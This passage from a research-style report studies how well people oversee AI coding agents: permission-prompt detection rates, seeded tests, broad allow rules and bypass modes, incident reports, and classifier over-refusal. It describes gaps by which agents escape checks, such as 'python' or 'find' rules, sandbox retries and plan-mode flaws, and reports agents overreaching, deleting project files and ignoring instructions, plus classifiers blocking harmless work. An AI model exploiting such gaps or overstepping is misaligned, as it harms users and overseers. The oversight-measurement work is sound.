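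Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts without reading them in their own work. Others may have missed the command because dangerous prompts are so rare.

People who search for something are more likely to miss it when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the researchers cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%. One proposed reason is that people search less of each display before deciding that nothing is there. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks,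 real targets appear in well under 1% of cases, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Dangerous permission prompts may be equally rare. If so, breaks and shorter sessions would help with fatigue, but people would still miss many of the dangerous prompts.

Some prompts are also hard to judge even when read carefully. Zhong and colleagues point out that prompts show commands rather than their effects on files, and that a long one-line command can be difficult to interpret. If a user approves such a command, a detection rate counts a miss whether the user studied it but couldn't tell what it would do or clicked without looking.

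A smaller experiment suggests how much the setting matters. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass that nobody had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked an average of 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

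That is more than four times the detection rate of Anthropic's testers. This may be partly because overreach was common in Yan's experiment, making up 39% of the actions. The session was also too short for much fatigue to build up, and the prompts described each action in plain language. However, overreach isn't always dangerous, and participants may have approved some of it deliberately because they welcomed the help. Of these 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

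Yan's other results suggest that fewer prompts won't necessarily make people read more carefully. In a second group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions itself and passed the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the user in prompts that didn't recommend an answer. These users approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the 40.3% approved by the group that saw all 18 prompts.

### How far the 13.6% applies

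Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when announcing that it would become the default. Its article doesn't list the test commands, so outsiders can't check whether they happened to suit the classifier. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found it easy to believe that auto mode is safer than constant approvals, but noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

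The conflict of interest affects the comparison between the classifier and people more than the finding about people. A favourable choice of commands could raise the classifier's 89%, and clearly dangerous commands may be easier for it to catch than real ones. In a March test by Anthropic, an earlier version missed about one in six of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The choice of commands is less likely to explain the human detection rate of 13.6%, unless many commands were dangerous in ways that a person couldn't recognise from the prompt. Anthropic could answer that objection by publishing the commands.

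It also matters who the testers were and what they had at stake. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but its chart caption calls them paid developers. Testers who rarely use a command line might not recognise a dangerous command. People paid to finish a coding task, with nothing of their own at risk, may also care mainly about finishing it. Both factors could make them less careful than Hanne would be with her hospital software. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful, but that effect was probably smaller.

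Data from real work is consistent with the experiment but has its own limitations. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for harm. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These people were working on their own projects, so having nothing at stake can't explain the difference. But they also chose their own mode, and people may choose manual approval because their work is riskier. The percentages are based on flagged sessions, not all sessions, so any difference in how often the systems flag each mode would distort the comparison.

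Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points rather than the same people as they tired. Testers who reach their fiftieth prompt may be those who approve quickly, in which case they would have missed the command early on too. Later prompts may also come from a different stage of the work, such as running tests instead of exploring files, where a dangerous command could be less conspicuous. The classifier's flat block rate suggests that the later commands weren't harder to judge, at least for a classifier, but it doesn't rule out a difference between the people. The article doesn't report how many testers were in the late group. If there were 100, a result of 5% would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

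A decline during long sessions is still the most likely interpretation, since it fits users' experience and decades of research on monitoring. The size of the decline is much less certain, so an employer shouldn't assume that its own developers stop 17% of dangerous commands in the morning and 5% by the afternoon.

### What people can report about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could select more than one answer to a question.

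| Statement | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Pays close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Has limited or declining attention to permissions | 25.2% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |

The answers depended heavily on the wording. Seven in ten respondents said they paid close attention, but fewer than half said they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful, while only a quarter chose the statement about limited or declining attention. The researchers think the real share who have become less careful is probably higher, because people tend to describe their own behaviour favourably. Their sample came from professional contacts, social media and online communities, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely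 to respond.

The 13.6% detection rate doesn't show that most of the 47.7% who say they read carefully are wrong, because the two studies involved different people and asked different questions. Someone can also read carefully on most days and still miss an important command, or read every word of it without understanding what it would do. To find out how well self-reports predict detection, researchers have to collect both from the same people.

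Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a related task in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent wrote code that contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. Participants missed the mistake in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a mistake as when they had fixed one, so their confidence gave almost no indication of whether a mistake remained. A better display doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

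Ratings of effort were more informative. Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. The 16 participants who caught one hidden mistake and missed another rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Comparisons between people were much weaker, because one person's 4 may be another person's 3. An employer could therefore learn something if Hanne's rating fell from one month to the next, but not if it was merely lower than a colleague's. This evidence comes from people reviewing code for several minutes, so it may not apply to permission prompts, which might get only a second.

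Self-reports are most useful for explaining why people do or don't read permission prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Interviewees described skipping prompts when a deadline was close, and relaxing when the agent ran in a sandbox. An employer needs these reasons to choose a remedy, and a log wouldn't reveal them. The researchers also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so software shouldn't treat them as evidence of what the user would want in future.

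Logs may offer a partial check on these accounts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. This measure seems more useful than response time alone, but a lack of questions proves little when the prompt is clear. An employer would need to check any such measure against a seeded test before relying on it.

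### Running a seeded test

Organisations often check human oversight against a list of requirements. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples, such as whether the person knows that they tend to trust the AI system too much and whether they have a stop button. Hanne could meet both requirements on the afternoon when she approves every prompt without reading it. The paper contrasts such lists with experiments that test whether oversight works, which provide better evidence but need people experienced in user research.

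Airports already run seeded tests on a large scale with threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. The same approach can work for permission prompts, with some changes.

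**Making the swap harmless.** The agent's harness holds back the real command and displays the test text instead. It must never run the test text, whatever the user answers. After the user answers, it should show the original prompt, so that the real command doesn't run without approval. The test text should refer only to servers and folders that don't exist, because a user might copy it into a terminal. If the user chooses "don't ask again", the harness must discard the resulting allow rule. The security team should have a list of active test items, or it may respond to a developer's report as if the agent had really tried to delete a database.

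Each test item has to fit the work around it. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected images look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenes. A command to erase a customer database while Hanne is correcting a typo would be just as implausible, and would overstate how well she detects plausible dangers. Before the test, a few developers should judge the items with plenty of time and clear instructions to look for danger. If they recognise only 60% of the items, then attention alone could raise detection to roughly 60% at best, and the remaining misses would come from the prompts or from a lack of knowledge.

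The mix of items should also stay the same from one period to the next. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden mistakes that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An employer that used easier items in the spring than in the autumn would record a decline in attention even if attention had not changed. It can avoid this by drawing from the same pool each time, keeping the pool secret, and gradually adding new items as people start to recognise the old ones.

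**Measuring false alarms.** A user who rejects every prompt has a detection rate of 100%, so testers also need the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the user rejects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure, d′ ("d-prime"). It equals *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false positive rate), where *z* converts a percentage into its position on a standard normal curve. A score of 0 means that the user can't tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

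Suppose a training course raises detection from 14% to 30%, but developers now stop 10% of harmless prompts instead of 3%. Their d′ goes from 0.80 to 0.76. They have become more suspicious, which may be useful, but they are no better at telling which prompts are dangerous. To calculate the false positive rate, the employer should leave out rejections of commands that were dangerous. It should also ask for a reason in a small sample of rejections, to separate those made on safety grounds from those where the developer wanted something else.

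**Getting consent.** Anthropic's testers agreed to an evaluation without knowing its exact purpose. Employees are in a weaker position because refusing may feel risky. A reasonable compromise is to announce that test prompts will appear during the year, without saying when, and to explain what the employer will record and who will see it. Employees should be able to opt out without giving their manager a reason. The report should include the share who opt out, since those who stay may be more careful.

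Individual results should not affect pay or discipline. Airports send screeners who score badly for more training, which makes sense because finding weapons is their job, but Hanne's job is to write software. Her low score may also depend more on the 70 prompts she received that day than on how carefully she reads them. Developers who expect punishment will warn each other about the test items or reject anything unusual, so the results will no longer reflect normal work.

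**Deciding how often to test.** Frequent tests change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare Ts in ordinary displays when the researchers mixed in extra displays with a known T and gave feedback after each. In a further experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra displays contained it. A programme that planted only deletion commands might therefore teach developers to notice deletions while they continued to miss uploads of private data.

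Those extra displays made up one in six of the total, far too many for a measurement of normal attention. One test item in 500 prompts would be a sensible starting point. If one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, these tests triple the share of prompts that look dangerous, but such prompts remain rare. Hanne would see a test about once every seven working days. Some employers may want more frequent tests to keep people alert, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier study, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

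The harness should choose the item's position in the session at random in advance, for example the 10th or the 60th prompt. To measure fatigue, the analyst should compare early and late items only among sessions that lasted at least 60 prompts. This avoids the problem with Anthropic's comparison, where people who reached later prompts may have differed from those who didn't.

**Choosing a sample size.** The number of items, *n*, depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a detection rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, a simple formula for 95% confidence is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*². The last two rows below use the standard formula for comparing two rates, with an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

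| Aim | Test items needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 15% to within 5 points | 196 |
| Estimate a rate near 15% to within 2 points | 1,225 |
| Detect a fall from 17% to 5% | About 103 in each period |
| Detect a fall from 15% to 10% | About 683 in each period |

These numbers hold only if each item goes to a different person. Several items answered by Hanne carry less information than the same number answered by different people, because she is likely to be consistently careful or careless. Analysts correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of items per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's answers. Suppose Hanne's employer has 60 developers, each answering 70 prompts a day. If one prompt in 500 is a test, each developer sees about 8.4 items in a quarter of 60 working days, or 504 in total across all developers. If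 *r* is 0.2, these are worth about 203 independent items, which is just enough for a margin of 5 points.

A firm with ten developers would get the equivalent of only 34 independent items in a quarter, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Testing the same ten people for longer would help little, because at this correlation they can never provide the equivalent of more than 50. The firm would do better to pool its results with other firms that use the same product and test items. Tracking a change within the same group takes somewhat fewer items than the table shows, because stable differences between people partly cancel out.

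A debriefing straight after the user answers should explain that the prompt was a test, what the command would have done, and which part of the text gave it away. This is also the best moment to ask whether the user read the prompt, because the employer can then compare the answer with what the user did. People who approved the item need the explanation most. Airport systems notify screeners as soon as they find a planted threat, which also keeps them from treating it as real.

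A debriefing may make people more careful for a short time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and come from only a few people, but testers should still wait at least a day before showing the same person another item. They should also mark every test in the agent's log, so that an auditor who later finds Hanne's approval of a command to delete patient records knows the command was fake.

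## Counting safeguards that users switch off or exempt themselves from

A log of permission prompts covers only the actions that still need a person's approval. Suppose Hanne's agent runs 200 commands in a day that would each cause a prompt in manual mode, and 130 of them begin with "python". After she allows all Python commands, she sees 70 prompts. If she answered each one carefully, the log would show only careful review, although 65% of the commands ran unchecked. On her night in bypass mode, the log would be almost empty.

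Settings files list the allow rules that users have saved, and session records give the permission mode of each session. Together they show standing circumvention, in which a user's single choice keeps removing checks until someone reverses it.

### Anthropic's figures for June 2026

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for Claude Code, it also published figures on how users had set up the tool in June 2026. The percentages measure different things, although they look similar.

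| Figure | What Anthropic counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | Users who had written an allow rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) | Active command-line users |
| 5% | Users who allowed every shell command | Active command-line users, or only those with a rule |
| 43% | Other users who allowed a whole programming language, such as Python | The same group as the 5% |
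| 62% | Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users, with no further definition |
| 25% | Sessions that began in bypass mode | Interactive sessions |

Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear which group the 5% and 43% are shares of. If they are shares of all active command-line users, then 97% of those who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of users with a rule, then only about 24% of active users have a very broad rule.

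Some outside evidence favours the lower figure. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found rules for any Python command in 14.5% of files, for any command in Node (which runs JavaScript) in 14.4%, and for starting a new shell in 2.6%. Even with no overlap, these rules would appear in only 31.5% of files, far below 97%. But UpGuard counted files, and a person with ten projects may have a broad rule in only one of them. Its count also came out in January 2026, nearly seven months before Anthropic's. Developers normally keep these files private, so those who published them may be unusual.

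The 62% combines choices with very different effects. Someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a spell-checking tool counts the same as someone who works in bypass mode every day. The figure also includes users who tried bypass mode once and disliked it.

The 25% is a share of sessions, so people who start many sessions have more influence on it. Suppose 10 users start 100 sessions in bypass mode, while 90 others start 300 sessions in other modes. A quarter of the sessions begin in bypass mode, but only a tenth of the users chose it. The figure also includes sessions in sealed containers, which don't count as circumvention here, and leaves out sessions where the user switched to bypass mode later. The 25% and the 49.5% can't meaningfully be added, because one person can have allow rules and also use bypass mode, where the rules have no effect.

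OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, offer little to compare with these figures, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude Code's users are unusually relaxed about safeguards. Trębacz and colleagues gave no percentage for the "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users who allowed all Python commands. They reported that by April 2026 most Codex desktop usage inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text the model processed, ran in auto-review mode. That doesn't show how many employees had switched to full access, Codex's equivalent of bypass mode. Cursor's guide to its approval settings, *Run Modes*, contains no usage figures.

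### Why allowing one language allows everything

An allow rule compares the text of a command with a pattern. A rule for "python" covers every command that starts with that word, whatever the program then does. The agent often writes the program itself, and the program can start any other program. If Hanne allows Python but not deletion, the agent can still delete a file from within a Python program, and she won't see a prompt. This can happen without a malicious model, because an agent that can't complete a task with one command will often try another.

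A deny rule, which blocks matching commands in every mode, is a partial remedy because it also matches the text of a command. Blocking the usual deletion command leaves many other ways to delete a file. In 52 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a filter checked a command's text and missed its effect. Few users write deny rules anyway. UpGuard found deny rules in only 1.1% of files.

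Rules that allow some harmless-looking commands are just as broad. The "find" command searches for files, but it can also run another command on each file it finds. Rules for "find" appeared in 29% of UpGuard's files, twice as many as rules for Python. Anthropic's count of language rules probably leaves out rules for "find", so it may understate how many users have in effect allowed everything.

A broad allow rule can also weaken the sandbox. By default, Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and according to Anthropic, an allow rule can approve that retry without a prompt. A stricter sandbox setting turns these retries off. In Codex, allow rules let commands run outside the sandbox on the first attempt. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to its automatic reviewer, warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" the reviewer is meant to guard.

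Users don't always mean to set rules this broad. UpGuard describes how Claude Code offers to save a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions. The rule has to cover small variations, so the suggested version may allow a command with any options. A user who accepts it may only have wanted to stop being asked to approve one test.

### Why the trend can't simply continue

Anthropic reported that the share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. At that rate, it would rise from 49.5% to 100% in about a year.

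The same growth would appear if 2% of the users without a rule wrote their first one each week. With 50.5% of users without a rule, that adds about one percentage point a week. But this group shrinks, so the share of users with a rule would reach about 82% after 50 weeks, compared with 99.5% on the straight line. The share rises because old rules stay in place while users add new ones, even though nobody in this example becomes more willing to write rules. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, "don't ask again" is permanent for a shell command in that project, but for file edits it lasts only until the session ends.

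The group of active users changes too. If many beginners join with empty settings files, the share of users with a rule could fall even while every existing user adds more rules. Experienced users may also allow more actions because they have learned which ones are safe, so growth in the number of rules isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

Auto mode became the default in August 2026, and later versions extended this to all plans, so later figures are hard to compare with June's. Users in auto mode see far fewer prompts, so they have fewer occasions to save a rule. Auto mode also suspends the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they take effect again when the user switches to another mode. Counts from settings files after August therefore include many broad rules that are inactive.

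This change would distort the share of sessions in which a broad rule was in effect less. It would also have less effect on the number of new broad rules per 1,000 prompts shown, because that rate adjusts for users having fewer occasions to write one.

### What 290 incident reports can show

Settings show how many people have removed a check but not what happened to them afterwards. Zhong and colleagues, who propose a filesystem that lets users undo an agent's changes, started with the outcomes and collected reports of agents that misused files. They took 205 from GitHub's issue pages (where users report faults), 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

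Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without showing any harm from it. To label the causes, the researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own, reviewed its output and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review in 105.

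In the last group, 80 reports involved actions approved in advance and 31 involved uninformative prompts. These add up to 111, so at least six reports had both problems. A user might find the prompts impossible to judge and then turn them off.

Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports, in some cases because they had blocked legitimate work. According to Zhong and colleagues, repeated offers to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it entirely. The 41 also include reports of sandboxes that protected too little, leaving files inside them exposed, so the figure isn't the number of people who turned one off. One user similarly switched off Cursor's protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

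The 80 reports with advance approval make up 27.6% of the collection, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode. This similarity is not enough to conclude that bypass mode is hardly riskier than the alternatives. That conclusion would rest on dividing the 3 other sessions for each one in bypass mode by the 2.6 other reports for each one with advance approval, which would give bypass mode about 1.1 times the risk per session.

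But the two percentages describe different sessions. The 25% is for one product in June 2026, while the reports cover 13 products over the two years to March 2026. Nobody knows what share of all those sessions ran without prompts, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed share of sessions without prompts | Relative risk implied by the 80 reports |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 |
| 25% | 1.1 |
| 40% | 0.6 |

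Under the last assumption, turning prompts off would appear to make users safer. Reporting habits could distort the result just as much. Someone who turned off the prompts and lost their files may be too embarrassed to post about it. If such users reported half as often as others, the true relative risk would be double the figure in the table. Many of the reports also come from researchers demonstrating an attack or describing a flaw, rather than from ordinary sessions.

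A fair comparison would need the number and length of sessions in each mode, and the same method of searching for harm in all of them.

### What users can switch off and administrators can lock

Most coding agents have some way to run without asking the user for approval. They differ in what else this turns off and in how firmly an employer can prevent it.

| Tool | Least protected mode | What administrators can lock | What to check |
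|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Bypass mode, with no prompts or classifier apart from a few hard stops | Can block bypass mode, auto mode or both | Launch options can remove even some hard stops |
| Codex | Full access, with no sandbox | Can forbid full access and require prompts for chosen commands | Codex may start without the employer's rules if it can't download them |
| Cursor | Run Everything, with no sandbox or classifier | Can choose which modes are available | Two users in the same mode can have very different exemptions |

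OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of control that administrators can set in Codex, requirements and managed defaults. Users can't override requirements, but they can change managed defaults during a session. Codex restores the defaults the next time it starts, so an auditor who looks only at the starting values would miss these changes. If Codex can't download the requirements that the employer set online and has no valid saved copy, it continues without them. The auditor therefore needs to know which requirements each session loaded, as well as which ones the employer wrote.

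In Cursor, the name of the mode is a poor guide to how protected a user is. New users have been unable to choose "Ask Every Time" mode since May 2026, but they can get the same effect by using "Allowlist" mode with an empty list. Someone with 200 commands on the list is also in Allowlist mode, but with less protection. Claude Code has a similar problem with plan mode, in which the agent is supposed to propose changes without making them. If the user made bypass mode available when starting a terminal session, Claude Code doesn't enforce that restriction, and an edit during planning runs without a prompt.

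Different defaults make it difficult to compare tools. When Zhong and colleagues compared six tools, the sandbox was on by default in Codex and Cursor and optional in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot. OpenCode, an open-source agent, had none. Someone who counted sessions without a sandbox would find more of them in Claude Code than in Codex even if no user had changed a setting or circumvented anything.

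A changed setting may not reflect a user's decision either. In *Run mode not respected*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user complained that a prompt to run one command included a pre-ticked box that switched the agent to automatic review from then on. A reply to another complaint, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, defended suggesting automatic review because it is safer for most people, who approve every command without thinking. Even if that is true, an employer that saw the mode change could wrongly assume that its developers had all chosen it deliberately.

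Other products have comparable switches. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* lists a bypass mode for its coding agent, Agentforce Vibes. Delegate, an agent from the office automation company UiPath, has a switch that turns off the sandbox for shell commands, so they run with the user's full rights. Fewer switches can mean either more protection or less. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off approvals in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, but they also found no way to set any permissions in its agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

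### Which settings to read

An audit should establish which checks applied in each session. For that, it needs:

- every settings file that applies to the user, including those for the organisation, the project and the individual machine
- launch options, which can override settings for a single session
- the permission mode at the start of each session and every later change, with whoever or whatever made it
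- whether the sandbox was on, and whether commands could run outside it
- which of the employer's rules the agent had loaded

Reading one settings file won't show an auditor every exemption in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, a project's setting usually replaces the user's own, but permission rules from different files are combined. One broad rule in any of them is therefore enough to exempt the user. Anthropic also notes that tools the user has allowed for a particular project can appear in a separate file in the home folder. The launch option that removes Claude Code's last prompts before dangerous deletions has no effect when placed in a settings file, so an auditor won't find it there.

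Written instructions to the agent don't belong in the count of active safeguards. Many projects have a file called CLAUDE.md, in which developers tell Claude Code what to do and what to avoid. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined the security rules in 481 of these files and found that only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close a match has to be. The model may still follow the other rules, but nothing stops it if it doesn't. In 56 of the 290 incident reports, the model hadn't followed an instruction, sometimes because the instruction had dropped out of its working memory during a long session.

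Software can do most of the reading, but it makes mistakes that a second program may repeat. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned agent configurations in 3,171 public GitHub repositories for *Scanning the Harness*. Their scanner misread a documented exception to the permission rules, and so did the automatic check meant to catch its errors. The researchers recommend checks specific to each product version. An auditor can also try a harmless command on a test machine and see whether a prompt appears.

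### Grading a rule's breadth

Simply counting allow rules is misleading, because forty narrow rules can be safer than one broad one. Four grades are enough for most purposes. The last column gives the share of UpGuard's files that contained each example.

| Grade | What the rule allows | Examples | Share of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One fixed command | The project's test command | Not reported |
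| 2 | One program with any options, where mistakes are easy to undo | Saving changes to the project's local history | 24.5% |
| 3 | Unlimited deletion, downloading, uploading or publishing | Deleting files; transferring data with "curl"; publishing code with "git push" | 22.2%; 21.3%; 19.7% |
| 4 | Running any program | Python; Node; "find" | 14.5%; 14.4%; 29.0% |

Each user gets the grade of their broadest rule, as with the interlocks on machine guards, because one grade 4 rule makes the narrower ones irrelevant. Anthropic's list of rules that auto mode ignores is a good starting point for defining grade 4. It includes rules for every shell command, for whole programming languages and for package managers, which can run any script in a project.

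Apache Magpie's *permission-audit*, a free program that checks settings files, searches for similar patterns. Its documentation shows a file with 215 allow rules, including one that lets the agent run almost any code and that a person skimming the file could easily miss. But the program matches only the exact patterns on its list, so someone still has to grade unfamiliar rules.

Grade 1 isn't always safe. A test command runs whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just edited them. A sandbox handles this better than a narrower rule would.

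The grades measure what the agent could do unchecked. To measure what it did unchecked, the employer needs the share of commands that skipped a check because of a rule, which was 65% in Hanne's example. If the agent uses one grade 4 rule once a month and another 130 times a day, both need correcting, but the employer should correct the second one first.

### Recording isolated environments

Turning prompts off inside a sealed container doesn't count as circumvention, so each bypass session needs a record of where it ran. The record should include whether the environment had internet access, which passwords or keys it contained, which folders it shared with the user's own machine, and who last checked these facts. The program that starts the container can fill in most of this automatically. A machine's name isn't enough to establish where a session ran, because although Codex can apply different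 sandbox rules by machine name, OpenAI warns administrators not to treat a matching name as proof of a machine's identity.

The result can differ greatly from the raw count. Suppose an employer records 400 interactive sessions, of which 100 began in bypass mode. Sixty of those ran in containers without internet access, live passwords or shared folders, 30 ran on ordinary laptops, and ten ran in containers that could reach a few approved addresses. The raw rate is 25%, but the rate of circumvention is 7.5% if the employer excludes the last ten sessions and 10% if it includes them. The employer should publish both figures. If it published only the 10% and later stopped counting such sessions as circumvention, the drop to 7.5% would look like an improvement in behaviour.

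### When an exemption should expire

An exemption should last no longer than the reason for it. Hanne wanted to stop approving one Python test, so her rule could have ended with that session. If she runs the test every week, she should replace the rule with one that allows only that test command. Apache Magpie's documentation describes the same pattern, in which people add a broad rule "just for this session" and then forget it.

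For recurring work, 30 days is a reasonable limit on an exemption, with renewal only for rules that the agent has used in that time. No study supports that exact number. A much shorter limit would produce so many renewal requests that people might approve them unread, recreating the original problem. An exemption should end early if, for example, a product update changes what the rule covers or real customer data is added to a machine that previously held only test data.

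Michael and Roesner found that once users gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they couldn't revoke it in the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones regained it when the user reopened them. The only permanent remedies they found were uninstalling the app or, where available, using operating system features.

Making an exemption expire also requires knowing when it began. The allow rules in Claude Code's settings files are undated, and the program keeps only the five most recent backups of its configuration files. If Hanne's employer saved a copy of the settings every day, it would know when her Python rule appeared and could ask her about it while she still remembered the test.

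## Measuring how often harmless requests are refused

Hanne could silence her coding agent's prompts with an allow rule, but she has no such option when her chat assistant's classifier flags her request for toxicology test records. She can accept the fallback model's less detailed answer or get around the block. Every over-refusal leaves someone with harmless work facing the same choice. The over-refusal rate therefore indicates how much pressure users are under to circumvent a safeguard, and a company can measure it before anyone does so.

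Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. Tests with harmless prompts and samples of real traffic provide better evidence than one founder's impression, and complaints can add to both.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

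Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". That is narrower than over-refusal, which also includes harmless requests that the classifier is meant to block. Hanne's request was harmless, but Anthropic still blocks toxicology on purpose, because the same knowledge can help a poisoner. Blocking her request was therefore not a false positive, and a perfect classifier would also have blocked it.

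The two definitions can give opposite impressions of the same product. Anthropic charges users for some blocked requests, including those blocked by the biology classifier, and explains on a help page that its false positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for. On the same page, it advises against using Fable models for professional biology research because they block so much of it.

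The choice of denominator matters just as much. Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

The classifier blocked 200 of 9,990 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 2%. Those 200 made up 96% of its 209 blocks. The company could correctly quote the 2% and a critic the 96%, but the 2% better measures how often the classifier gets in the way of harmless work. The 96% mostly reflects how rare harmful requests are, and it would be high even for a very good classifier.

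### Benchmarks of harmless prompts

Researchers first measured over-refusal with lists of harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest, an early example, includes questions such as how to kill a process on a computer, which a model may refuse because of the word "kill". It also includes harmful questions with similar wording, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench, a later benchmark, showed large differences between model families. It also cites XSB, a benchmark on which the model Qwen2-VL fully refused 23.4% of harmless prompts.

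Models have improved on prompts of this kind. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. However, those results provide little information about the separate classifiers that screen requests to Fable for biology and cybersecurity content. A benchmark has to include these classifiers to measure what users experience.

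*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test from June 2026, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
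| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so Fable's safeguards caused the blocks, not the format of the questions.

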